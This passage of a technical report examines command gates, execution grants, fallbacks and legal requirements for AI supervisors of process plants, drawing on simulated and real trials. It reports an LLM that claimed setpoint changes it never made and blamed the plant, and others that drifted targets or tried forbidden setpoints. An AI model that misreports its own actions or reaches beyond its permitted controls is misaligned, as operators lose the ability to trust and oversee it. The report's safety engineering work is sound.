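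Wu and colleagues propose a way to prevent this. The AI system must first fill in every detail of the command, including the reactor, the recipe version and the size of each charge. Software then writes the command in a standard format and calculates a hash, a short code that in practice changes if any detail changes. Approval can then lead to an execution grant, which is permission to carry out the command with that hash. The grant works once, expires after a set time, and can be revoked sooner.

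When the AI system tries to use the grant, the software checks the command again. The hash must match, the grant must still be valid, and the safety rules and evidence must not have changed since the software made its decision. Checking these conditions, using up the grant and carrying out the command must happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise two copies of the command could both run, or a condition could change after the check. In a trial with simulated financial transfers, Wu and colleagues made 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant and repeated this 100 times. Exactly one attempt succeeded each time.

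The method needs some adjustment for a plant. A database can check and complete a transfer in one step, but a stirrer can stop a second after the gate has checked it, so the reactor still needs its interlock. Wu and colleagues also require the recorded context to be identical when the grant is used. If that context included an exact temperature of 80.2 °C, a slight change would make the approval useless. Engineers could instead record a condition such as "between 78 °C and 82 °C".

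Wang and colleagues already use a simpler version in their laboratory. Each command needs a token for its exact contents before it can reach the equipment. The software issues the token after a successful simulation, or a person issues it by hand. The software also stores approvals for scripts that have passed, so it can skip the simulation if the agent submits an identical script. These approvals don't expire, so if someone tightens a safety limit, a script that passed under the old limit can still run until an operator cancels its approval. Wu and colleagues' design avoids this problem because any change to the rules makes earlier grants unusable.

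An exact approval can still be wrong. Wu and colleagues point out that their method doesn't establish that the evidence was true, that the equipment will carry out the command correctly, or that there is no other route to the equipment. If the chemist approved 20 kg because of an error in the recipe, the grant would still permit exactly 20 kg.

### What the plant does after a blocked command

Blocking a command prevents one danger, but any real problem the AI system was responding to remains. In Vyas and colleagues' design, the LLM receives the reason for the rejection and tries again until it runs out of attempts and a fallback takes over. A specific reason, such as which limit the plan would exceed and by how much, helps the LLM find an acceptable plan faster than a plain refusal would. Vyas and colleagues suggest limiting repeated failures of the same kind instead of total attempts.

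The invented reactor would need a time limit as well. If each attempt takes 40 seconds, four attempts take 160 seconds. In that time, a batch warming by 5 °C a minute would go from the 95 °C alarm to about 108 °C, just below the 110 °C trip.

The simplest fallback is to hold the last accepted value. Du and Chan describe this as the normal response when an LLM fails to respond in time, much as a controller keeps its last setting when a network message is lost. This works well for a temperature setpoint of 80 °C in a steady batch, but holding a feed rate is dangerous if the cooling fails. At a feed rate of 1.8 kg a minute with no cooling, the contents would warm by 1.8 °C a minute, from 80 °C to 110 °C in about 17 minutes. A held feed rate should therefore expire unless the supervisor renews it.

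The plant can also return to conventional control, with fixed setpoints that engineers have already tested. This is usually the best choice if the AI system has failed and the equipment is working, but it can make things worse if the equipment is faulty. In Vyas and colleagues' stirred-tank example, deposits gradually reduce the cooling, and the conventional controller responds by opening the cooling valve further. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature keeps rising until someone reduces the flow into the tank. A suitable fallback for that fault would return to conventional control and also reduce the flow. Some processes have no conventional controller to return to. At Yokkaichi, operators used to move the valves by hand, so the fallback depends on someone still being able to do it.

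Shutting down is the obvious choice when nothing else is clearly safe, but it takes time and has to happen in the right order. On the sputtering machine, an abort took about 30 seconds, although the agent received its reply much sooner. A message that needed an operator's answer could stall the shutdown. The machine also had no defined safe state for a pause, so pausing after a fault did not close any valves, and the gas kept flowing.

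A badly designed shutdown of the invented reactor could cut the power to everything at once. This would stop the feed, but also the stirrer and the cooling pump, leaving unreacted reagent in a vessel with no way to remove its heat. A better sequence would close the feed valve, turn off the heating and keep stirring and cooling until the reagent had reacted.

Engineers need to choose a fallback for each kind of command and plant condition. If the gate blocks a higher temperature setpoint during a normal batch, the reactor can stay at the old setpoint. If it blocks a feed command because the stirrer has stopped, the feed should go to zero while the cooling continues. These fallbacks should run on equipment that still works when the AI supervisor's computer is off, because a crash of that computer may be why the plant needs them.

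## Do such rules work when they are tested?

The evidence on process plants comes from a few small trials, mostly in simulation. Rosenthal tested a command gate on a simulated distillation column, and Joo and Kim tested one on real air-handling equipment. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, checked LLMs' plans for recovering from faults in two simulated plants. According to the trade magazine Elektroniktidningen, AI agents monitored a simulated timber dryer at RISE, a Swedish research institute.

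| Source | Plant | AI system | Checks on its commands | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal | Simulated distillation column | One LLM in the gate tests | Nine limits, tested by simulating 30 minutes ahead | The same LLM without a gate, and conventional control without an LLM |
| Joo and Kim | Real air-handling plant | Two LLMs | A permitted setpoint, a range, recent changes by people, and the size and timing of changes | No runs without the checks |
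| Vyas and colleagues | Simulated mixing tanks and stirred-tank reactor | Two small LLMs | Interlocks, operating limits and a simulation | No runs without the checks |
| Elektroniktidningen | Simulated timber dryer | Several models, which it does not name | Fixed limits on what the agents could request | Not reported |

### A distillation column with and without a gate

Rosenthal's study is the most detailed of these, though it is a single-author preprint from July 2026 and covers one simulated distillation column. A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, so that the lighter component leaves mostly at the top and the heavier one at the bottom. In this standard academic model, the top product should be 99% light component and the bottom product only 1%. Correcting one product disturbs the other, which makes the column a demanding test.

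Rosenthal compared four arrangements:

- simple conventional controllers with fixed targets
- model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the column to choose its moves, also with fixed targets
- an LLM that could change the MPC's targets every five minutes
- the same LLM with a gate that checked each proposal

The two LLM arrangements differ only in the gate, so comparing them isolates the gate's effect. Each run covered one simulated hour, in which the LLM made 12 proposals. In most runs, the flow or composition of the incoming feed changed abruptly after five minutes.

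The gate's nine limits covered the purity of both products, the amount of liquid at the top and bottom of the column, the range of the actuators, and whether the predicted flows and compositions were physically possible. If the simulation predicted a breach, the gate kept the last target it had accepted and logged which limit would be breached and by how much. If it had not yet accepted a target, the run ended.

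Rosenthal measured performance by adding up the error over the hour:

$$\text{IAE} = \int_0^{60} |e(t)|\, dt,$$

where $e(t)$ is the distance of the product's composition from its target, as a fraction, and $t$ is in minutes. An error of 0.01 that lasted the whole hour would score 0.6.

The gate did best at an operating point with a high feed flow, after the flow had jumped by another 20%. Without the gate, the LLM went wrong in 6 of 10 runs. It used the disturbed column's composition as its new target, so the target moved as the column drifted. In one example, the bottom product was heading for 69% light component instead of 1%. The gate cut the worst score from 11.46 to 0.774, which reduced the average error over the hour from about 0.19 to about 0.013. At a second operating point, where 5 of 10 runs without the gate went wrong in a similar way, it cut the worst score from 9.48 to 0.604.

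This is a large improvement on a badly behaved LLM, but a plant could do better without using the LLM for this job. In disturbance tests at 16 operating points, MPC with fixed targets had a near-worst (95th percentile) score of about 0.38. The LLM without a gate scored 3.90, about ten times as high.

The LLM did have an advantage when it had to bring the column back from far off target, with a near-worst score about 36% of MPC's. But about half of its 800 runs of this kind did not finish, and the gated runs covered only disturbances. A gate might remove the advantage, because a column that starts outside its purity limits will breach them for a while whatever the LLM proposes. A rule against any breach in the next 30 minutes could therefore reject even the right move.

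Rosenthal advises leaving routine control to MPC and calling on a gated LLM only when the plant needs a new plan, but he has not tested that combination.

### Why the gate missed the start of the drift

The gate limited the damage but did not prevent the drift, because it checked each proposal separately. Suppose the bottom product has drifted from 1% to 1.2% light component and the LLM proposes 1.2% as the new target. (The column's limit was 3%, and the two steps in this example are invented.) The gate simulates 30 minutes at that target and accepts it because the column stays steady and well inside its limits. Five minutes later the product has reached 1.5%, the LLM proposes that as the target, and the gate accepts again.

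Each forecast correctly predicts what the column would do if the target stayed the same. The danger comes from the LLM's later proposals, which the gate does not simulate. In Rosenthal's runs, all nine limits still had margin when the drift began.

The gate's fallback was the last accepted target. By the time the gate blocked a proposal, that target had drifted close to the limit, so the gate held the column there. None of the runs that Rosenthal checked for recovery returned to within 0.001 of the original target before the hour ended. In an earlier set of runs, 7 of 48 blocks stopped the LLM from returning to the original target, because the simulation predicted that such a large jump was physically impossible. This did not happen again when he repeated the test.

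Rosenthal also added one instruction to clarify the prompt, which could have meant either holding the operator's target or tracking the column. With the new prompt, the LLM went wrong in none of 20 runs at the two operating points where it had drifted before. At the first point, the median score was 0.126 with the new prompt and no gate, compared with 0.486 with the old prompt and the gate.

The improved prompt outperformed the gate here, which is some evidence against the view that prompts are the weakest place for a rule. But the new instruction fixed one misreading, in one LLM, that Rosenthal had already found, whereas the gate contained the drift without anyone having diagnosed its cause. The ten runs at each operating point were also numerically identical, so they are closer to two tests than to 20.

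A gate can help hold the process to its specification, although Rosenthal concludes that this is the LLM's job and that the gate should only limit the damage. It can compare each proposal with the operator's original target as well as with the plant's limits. A rule that let the bottom target move by at most half a percentage point in total would have stopped the drift at 1.5%, without any forecast. The invented reactor's limit on the total change in a batch works this way. Rosenthal did not test such a rule, but Joo and Kim's software had one, and it refused nine commands.

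### When the target sits on the limit

Over the main set of gated runs, the gate checked 1,839 proposals and blocked 590. It blocked 534 of these because the target for the top product, 99% light component, was also the upper limit. After a disturbance, the conventional controllers settled above the target by between 0.00004 and 0.0006 as a fraction. The gate's tolerance was one millionth, so it treated this ordinary offset as a breach.

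Rosenthal predicted before the runs that the gate would block almost nothing under normal operating conditions. Instead, it blocked 11 of the 12 proposals in every run in three of the five scenarios. At an operating point with a low feed flow, all 50 runs ended at the first proposal, even though the LLM had proposed exactly what the operator wanted. The simulated column overshot the limit by about 0.0005 within six seconds, before any disturbance, and the gate had no earlier target to fall back on. This made an operating point where the LLM behaved well unusable, while the column kept running at the points where the LLM drifted.

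It would be a mistake to read this as 534 false alarms. Rosenthal also sorted the 590 blocks by what they changed:

| Effect of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced an off-target proposal with the operator's target | 318 |
| Replaced the operator's target with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run | 51 |

At least 262 of the 590 blocks happened because of the misplaced limit and still corrected a poor proposal, since the counts for these two groups, 534 and 318, add up to 262 more than 590. After a 20% drop in feed flow under normal conditions, for example, the median score was 0.061 with the gate and 0.198 without it.

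But in those scenarios, the column ran at the operator's fixed target from the second proposal on, whatever the LLM sent. A company that looked only at the lower error would credit the gate, even though switching the LLM off could have given the same benefit. To notice this, the company would need to know how many proposals the gate had let through.

This limit also may not have belonged in the gate. A top product slightly purer than 99% may waste some energy, but it seems unlikely to endanger anyone. Engineers who worked back from hazards would probably have made it a quality limit that raises a warning, and kept automatic blocking for limits whose breach could cause harm.

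When a limit protects something, engineers have to choose it together with the target and leave room between them for overshoot and measurement error. The invented reactor, for example, has a maximum setpoint of 88 °C and an alarm at 95 °C. The largest lasting offset in the simulated column was about 0.00063, and the study gives no measurement error to add, so a target of 0.9893 would have left enough room below a limit of 0.99. Engineers can move only the target if the limit comes from the strength of a vessel, but they may be able to move either if it comes from a customer's specification. Rosenthal puts separating the target from the limit first among his suggested repairs, ahead of making the gate more lenient about brief overshoots at the start of a run, but he tested neither.

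A milder version of the problem appeared in Joo and Kim's trial. They asked an LLM to warm a test chamber by 0.6 °C by changing the setpoint for the supply air temperature. Their software limited the total setpoint change to 3 °C, enough to warm the chamber by only about 0.5 °C, since each degree adds 0.15 to 0.2 °C. The task was still possible because any rise between 0.3 and 0.9 °C counted as success, but an LLM aiming for 0.6 °C would probably run into the limit. One run ended after the software refused five requests in a row for changes beyond the limit.

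Rosenthal's gate also started its forecasts from an exact copy of the simulated column, so its model was perfect apart from future changes in the feed. No real plant can provide such a model. The fifth scenario was supposed to change the operator's target, but the test software held the target constant, so the study did not test how the gate handles a legitimate change of target. The gated runs used only DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and another LLM might drift more, less or in a different way.

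### Commands refused on real equipment

Joo and Kim's plant consists of commercial equipment and supplies very dry air to a test chamber that several research groups use daily. Each command from the LLM went through these checks in order:

1. Is this setpoint on the list for this run?
2. Is the value within the permitted range?
3. Has a person changed anything in the plant recently?
4. Does the change respect the absolute limits, the maximum step, the hourly and cumulative limits, and the waiting time between changes?

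The software logged every command, accepted or refused.

In eight runs, the LLM had to raise the dew point (a measure of moisture) of the air leaving the chamber. In the other six, it had to warm the chamber. Only one setpoint was on the list for each run. The LLM was given the goal but not which setpoint it could change or by how much, so it had to infer both from the refusals.

The software refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it, or 41%. Fifteen of these named a setpoint that was not on the list, nine exceeded the cumulative limit, and one was too large a step. No setpoint changed during the runs except through this software.

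Eleven of the 25 refused commands would have changed the temperature of the chilled water, which the plant's own documentation recommends adjusting together with the supply air. Those commands were sensible but broke a rule of the trial, so the 25 refusals can't be counted as 25 prevented accidents. An LLM that had been told its limits would presumably have broken them less often. Still, the result shows that an LLM with good knowledge of a plant may try any setpoint that seems relevant to its goal, so much of the protection comes from the list of permitted setpoints.

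Most of the other checks were tested little or not at all. The permitted range, the hourly limit and the waiting time never led to a refusal. Nobody changed a setpoint by hand during any run, so the check for recent changes by people was not tested. This is unfortunate, because an operator and an AI system adjusting the same equipment at once is one of the more likely problems in a plant. Joo and Kim also reported no deliberate faults in the live runs and no run without the checks for comparison.

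Their most worrying finding is that in at least 4 of the 14 runs, the LLM reported setpoint changes it had not made. No command gate could block these false reports. In one temperature run, it sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes, while its messages described five changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back. When it detected that the setpoint had not moved, it attributed the problem to the plant.

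For GLM-5.2, a large open-weight LLM, between 24% and 68% of the factual claims in a run lacked support in the evidence the model had at the time. For gpt-5.6-sol, a closed model that read the plant's data before every answer, the range was 4% to 19%. An operator who relied on the messages from that temperature run would have believed that the LLM was steadily adjusting the chamber, but the software's log showed that it was doing nothing. The record of an AI system's actions therefore has to come from the gate or the control system.

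### Trying again after a rejected plan

Vyas and colleagues provide performance figures for the kind of fault recovery that their tutorial describes, in which an LLM revises its plan after each rejection. They used two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which were already dated by 2026. Each model faced each fault ten times, and software told it which fault had occurred:

| Simulated fault | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
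|---|---|---|
| Mixing tanks: worn pump | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing tanks: faulty sensor | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing tanks: failed pump, blockage or leak | 10 of 10 for each | 10 of 10 for each |
| Reactor: deposits that reduce cooling | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Reactor: worn pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Whether a second attempt helped depended on why the first had failed. With the stuck cooling valve, GPT-4.1-mini always found an acceptable plan, typically after about two more attempts. GPT-4o-mini never recovered from a rejection with that fault, but it recovered in 44% of the runs that needed a correction with the worn mixing pump and 33% with the faulty sensor. Vyas and colleagues conclude that feedback can correct a slip but cannot make up for a model that persistently misunderstands the fault. A plant therefore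 gains little by allowing many attempts, and loses time. The reactor runs took about 50 seconds on average.

Most of the errors in the mixing tanks were extra activations. GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve that it needed, but it switched on others as well. With the worn pump, 71 of its 184 activations were wrong because it kept turning on the pump it was supposed to avoid. This supports listing the permitted devices for each recovery plan, as Vyas and colleagues also recommend. A gate with such a list would have stopped the extra activations without any simulation.

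The success rates are a better measure of the LLMs than of the checks. If the LLM used up its attempts on the reactor and a conventional fallback took over, Vyas and colleagues counted the run as a failure, even though the plant may have stayed safe. In a plant, the protection is working as intended when a fallback takes over after several bad plans. The study does not report how often the checks accepted a harmful plan or rejected a good one.

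The study also tested only faults already in its simulator. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator cannot check a plan for a truly new fault, the kind operators would most want help with.

### A sensor that slowly goes wrong

In the RISE simulation, AI agents monitored a timber dryer in a sawmill, diagnosed faults and requested actions within fixed limits. A humidity sensor gradually began to give false readings. According to Elektroniktidningen, none of the models tested identified the fault. The false readings led to damaged timber, and no alarm sounded.

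The magazine's short account omits the models' names, the number of runs, how fast the sensor drifted, and whether a conventional method would have detected the drift. It is therefore poor evidence of how well AI systems diagnose problems. But it is a clear example of damage that happens while an AI system stays within its permissions, and the same thing could happen with any controller that relies on a single sensor.

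Suppose the invented reactor's thermometer drifts downwards by 3 °C an hour. The controller adds heat to keep the reading at 80 °C, so the contents are actually at 83 °C after one hour and 95 °C after five. If the high alarm uses the same thermometer, it does not sound. The AI supervisor never changes the setpoint, so it breaks no setpoint rule and the gate has no command to block. After ten hours, the contents reach 110 °C and the trip acts, because it has its own thermometer.

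A second thermometer would reveal the drift much earlier, but only if software triggers an alarm when the two readings disagree. The earlier example rule, which forbade the supervisor to raise the setpoint when two thermometers differ by more than 3 °C, would not help here because nobody is trying to raise the setpoint. Engineers could also watch for a steady rise in the heating needed to hold 80 °C when nothing else has changed.

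RISE is working on another remedy, giving AI systems a description of each measurement that includes what the sensor measures, where it is, its unit, and which values are plausible. A temperature of 50 °C is normal in a timber dryer but could indicate a serious fault in a cooling system. The work is part of a project called OTTO, which runs until April 2029, according to *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*, a page from Vinnova, the Swedish agency that funds the project.

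Joo and Kim's study suggests that such descriptions help models avoid mistakes. Besides the live runs, they gave four LLMs nine tasks based on the plant's past records, each with a tempting wrong answer. The models avoided the main trap in 60.5% of trials when they saw only the names, units and quality flags of the measurements, and in 80.2% when they also received a written description of the sensors, the equipment and lessons from past incidents.

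Almost all of the gain came from tasks whose answer was in the description. In three such tasks, the rate rose by 45 to 70 percentage points. In two tasks based on incidents that the description did not cover, it rose by 13 points in one and fell by 3 in the other. So a description should help an AI system avoid a sensor that engineers already know is unreliable, but it would probably help much less with a sensor that has only just started to drift.

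### Evidence from operating plants

The learned controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant are a much larger use of AI than any of these trials. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that Yokogawa introduced them one part of the unit at a time. The preliminary results include 10–15% lower use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gas), about 5% lower electricity use and far fewer manual interventions.

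These figures come from the companies involved and concern efficiency. Engineer Live does not report how often an interlock blocked a command, the process crossed a limit, or operators took back control. The drop in manual interventions could mean that the process is steadier, that operators are leaving more to the controllers, or both. The plant shows that a company can run learned controllers beneath conventional protection, but the article gives no evidence of how often that protection was needed.

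None of these sources documents harm or a near miss from an AI system with control authority in an operating plant. This is weak evidence of safety, because suppliers and customers are unlikely to report accidents in their success stories, and a command that an operator corrects may be recorded only in the shift log. Incidents in which AI agents damage office computer systems provide little evidence of how an AI system behaves behind a plant's controllers, interlocks and trips.

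Joo and Kim's live runs don't show whether such rules work either. Even if none of the 14 runs caused harm, the true rate of harm could still be almost one run in five, at 95% confidence, since $0.81^{14}$ is about 0.05. Their plant conditions air for a test chamber, and a mistake there would usually do much less harm than one in a chemical reactor.

### What a plant should measure

The number of blocked commands says little by itself. It goes up when the AI system sends worse commands, and it also goes up when someone puts a limit in the wrong place. To judge a gate, engineers need to know how many of the blocked commands were harmful and how many harmful ones got through. Suppose they send 1,000 test commands to the invented reactor's gate, 50 of them harmful:

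| | Blocked | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful commands | 48 | 2 |
| Safe commands | 95 | 855 |

The gate misses 2 of 50 harmful commands (4%) and blocks 95 of 950 safe ones (10%). Engineers need both rates, because a gate that blocked every command would miss no harmful ones. About two-thirds of this gate's blocks (95 of 143) hit safe commands, so operators could easily come to see it as a nuisance.

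Engineers should report the results separately for each unacceptable action class and for protective commands, because averages can hide the errors that matter most. Failing to block one command that disables the trip is worse than failing to block ten that spoil a batch. Blocking a command to stop the feed is far worse than blocking a small rise in temperature.

By the calculation used earlier for planted requests, a gate would have to block 299 harmful commands in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%. The commands must also resemble those the AI system might really send, because 299 variations on an obviously excessive setpoint would be an easy test.

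A test also needs a way to decide which commands are harmful without relying on the gate. Rosenthal reports that his gate intercepted 100% of unsafe proposals, but acknowledges that this figure means little. A proposal counted as unsafe if the gate's own simulation predicted a breach, so the gate could hardly fail. The early steps of the drift counted as safe, although they led to the worst results in the study. A better test would use harmful commands from the hazard analysis, or classify each command by what the plant did over the following hours. It would also include whole sequences of commands and repeat some of them with a sensor that drifts.

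These trials cover recovery after a block better than any other measure, though each defines it differently. Rosenthal looked for a return to the original target within an hour and found none. In one of Joo and Kim's runs, the LLM switched to a permitted setpoint ten seconds after a refusal and reached its goal, while in another it repeated its request until the run ended. Vyas and colleagues measured how often the LLM found an acceptable plan. From the moment of the block, a plant should measure how long the process took to return to its normal range, how often the fallback had to take over, and how often the batch or unit had to shut down. It should include the cases in which the AI system never sent another useful command.

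## What do laws, standards and suppliers' terms require?

Whatever rules a company writes for its AI system, it must also follow the laws that apply to its plant. Authorities can fine a company that breaks a law or take a product off the market. Technical standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires them. Guidance such as CISA's is also voluntary. A supplier's terms bind the customers who accept them, and the supplier usually responds to a breach by cutting off access.

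### The EU Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, contains the nearest thing in EU law to a list of unacceptable action classes. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It mainly binds manufacturers, including any company that builds a machine for its own use.

Machinery here means an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system. The invented reactor's stirrer and motor fit this definition, but the heated vessel alone does not. Whether the whole reactor counts would depend on how far its machines work together as a single unit.

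Annex III of the regulation contains the safety requirements. Three of them apply to control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy:

- The control system must not make the machine act beyond "its defined task and movement space".
- The machine must be able to record data on its software's safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
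- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

The duty to stay within the defined task and movement space works like a list of permissions, because it rules out everything else. But the regulation gives no figures, so the manufacturer has to define both. For the invented reactor's stirrer, the definition might be "turn at 60 to 120 revolutions a minute while the lid is closed". If the manufacturer wrote only "stir the contents", the AI could choose any speed without leaving its task.

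Other parts of Annex III apply to machines with or without AI. Together they touch on all six of the classes that recur across industries:

| Class | What Annex III requires |
|---|---|
| Altering or bypassing protection | Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. Protective devices must stay fully effective or stop the machine |
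| Leaving the safe operating envelope | A self-evolving control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space |
| Starting with people exposed | The machine must not start unexpectedly. Operators must be able to check that the danger zone is empty, or the controls must prevent a start while someone is in it. If neither is possible, a warning must come first |
| Suppressing records or manual override | Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. A log must cover interventions and new versions of safety software for five years after each upload |
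| Acting on bad data or in an untested mode | Logic errors, hardware faults and lost network connections must not lead to hazardous situations |
| Widening its own authority | The ban on dangerous rule changes applies here too, and the machine must collect evidence of any change to its software |

Several of these requirements leave a judgement to the manufacturer. Machines in automatic mode may start without anyone's intervention if this creates no hazardous situation. A machine may also change a safety setting if the change could not create a hazardous situation, so the manufacturer has to decide which changes are harmless. A command gate could enforce a ban on all writes to safety settings much more easily.

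Even requirements worded as "shall not" are not always absolute. Under the general principles of Annex III, if the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible.

The regulation also gives no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving", according to Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, which suggests that the term covers more than many technologists would assume. It could mean only systems that keep learning in use, or it could also include a neural network that learned its behaviour in training and has not changed since. A manufacturer that freezes its model may therefore still have to meet the three extra requirements.

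Manufacturers can assess the compliance of many machines themselves, but the European Parliament lists six categories that an independent body must assess. Two of them concern machine learning. One covers safety components with self-evolving behaviour that ensure safety functions, and the other covers machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the compulsory assessment covers only the built-in system.

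A learned model would therefore need independent assessment if it stopped the invented reactor's stirrer when it detected a person, but not if it only set the stirrer's speed. A model that set the speed would still have to stay within the defined task.

The criteria for choosing these categories resemble those engineers use to decide on outright bans. They include the severity and reversibility of the harm, the number of people exposed and the chance of avoiding it. The European Union also considers uncertainty in the methods for assessing new technology, and that uncertainty can be a reason to require an independent check.

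Each member state sets its own penalties, which may include criminal penalties for serious infringements, and must notify the European Commission of them by 20 October 2026.

A plant that adds AI to a machine it already owns may avoid a new assessment. The regulation treats an unplanned change as a "substantial modification" only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Suppose the owner of the invented reactor connects an AI supervisor to the stirrer's speed control. If the existing guards and safety controls are still adequate, this is probably not a substantial modification, and no outside body has to examine the supervisor under this regulation.

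### When the AI Act treats a system as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes its heaviest requirements on AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's rules in July 2026.

An industrial AI system can qualify as high-risk in two main ways, both of which require it to be a safety component. One is through a list of uses, which includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not include chemical production.

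The other route is product law, under which an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, that falls under certain EU laws and requires third-party assessment. These laws cover pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, among other things. If the invented reactor ran under pressure, an AI-based trip sold to protect the vessel could well be high-risk.

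The Omnibus narrows the meaning of "safety component" by excluding AI systems used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, automation or quality control. It still includes any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An AI supervisor that raises a reactor's setpoint to increase output is difficult to classify, because it optimises performance but its failure could start a runaway reaction.

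Whether an AI system is a safety component may depend on whether the other safeguards are counted. A bad setpoint from the supervisor spoils a batch but hurts nobody if the alarm and trip work. Analysts who ignore those safeguards, as they do when listing unsafe control actions in STPA, would treat the same setpoint as a danger to everyone nearby. The European Union does not specify in these provisions which method to use. A cautious company would treat an AI system as a possible safety component if its mistakes appear as a starting event in the layer of protection analysis.

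Even then, the supervisor in the invented reactor might not be high-risk. Chemical plants are not among the listed uses, and the company may have bought the supervisor as separate software rather than as part of a regulated product. An AI system that could overheat a dangerous reaction might therefore be subject to fewer requirements under the Act than one that protects a town's heating supply.

For a high-risk system, the Act requires the following, among other things:

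- **Risk management (Article 9).** The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must identify known and foreseeable risks, reduce them and test the system throughout its life. The remaining risk must be acceptable.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** People must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and interrupt it in a way that leaves it in a safe state. The design must also take account of people's tendency to trust automated output too much.
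- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).** The system must cope with errors and faults, for example by means of backups or fail-safe plans, and resist attempts to manipulate it.

The plant that uses the system is a "deployer" under the Act. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs.

The EU AI Act's duties govern how companies design and supervise an AI system, and they don't specify which commands it must never send. Article 14 requires a way to stop the system, but engineers have to work out what a safe stop means for a vessel full of reacting chemicals. Article 9 requires risk reduction, but a provider who has never seen the plant cannot know that feeding reagent into an unstirred vessel is dangerous there.

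The Act prohibits some practices outright, such as social scoring and, from 2 December 2026, generating realistic intimate images of people without their consent. None of the prohibitions concerns the control of industrial equipment.

### Machinery moves out of the AI Act

Before the Omnibus, AI in machinery could fall under the detailed requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Union responded by moving machinery to Section B of the Act's list of product laws. According to EUROGIP, a French workplace-safety organisation, this excludes machinery from the Act's technical obligations.

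The Commission must reintroduce the requirements by adding health and safety rules for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, human oversight, robustness, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the machinery sector has its own harmonised standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show compliance.

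The Omnibus did not change the date on which the Machinery Regulation itself starts to apply. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its three requirements for self-evolving control systems |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in the listed uses, such as electricity and gas supply |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as pressure equipment. This is also the latest date for the new AI requirements for machinery |

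The Omnibus delayed the duties for listed uses by 16 months from the original date of 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were late.

AI systems already on the market get a further exemption. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A power company could therefore install a system in 2029 that has never had to meet those duties. The exemption also gives suppliers a reason to avoid major updates, including some that would make the system safer. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

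### IEC 61508 and IEC 61511

Functional safety standards are older than these laws and closer to a plant's daily work. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Regulators and courts may treat both as evidence of good practice, although neither is a law.

IEC 61508 defines a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". Engineers must therefore identify the event to prevent before they can specify the function. In the invented reactor, the event is a runaway reaction, and the function is the 110 °C trip. The standard covers how to make this function reliable enough, but engineers get the temperature from their own analysis of the reaction.

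IEC 61511 requires companies to keep their normal control system separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the safety instrumented system, unless they have built the control system to the standard's requirements for safety systems. Companies must also control bypasses of the safety system and changes to its program, and assess its security.

Because the AI supervisor is part of normal control, this requirement rules out giving it write access to the trip, even though the standard has no specific rule about AI. This ban has a firmer basis in existing standards than any other that experts propose for AI in plants.

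Using AI inside a safety function is harder to reconcile with these standards, as the debate over AI trips shows. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" in safety software at SIL 2 and above. This advice applies to the safety function itself, so it doesn't stop a company from using an LLM to plan recovery from a fault while a conventional trip protects the plant.

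### How TR 5469 classifies uses of AI

TR 5469 offers an example of how to classify AI by its effect on a safety function. Its levels run from A1, where AI can make decisions within the safety system, to D, where it has no effect on the safety function. For the invented reactor, they might look like this:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example in the invented reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A learned model that trips the reactor |
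| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions automatically | A model that looks for faults in the trip's thermometer |
| B1 | Used only to develop the safety system, and the resulting function can make decisions automatically | A tool that generates the trip's logic |
| B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, and the resulting function cannot make decisions automatically | A tool that helps to develop a diagnostic display |
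| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The AI supervisor that changes setpoints |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A model that forecasts energy bills from data sent over a one-way link |

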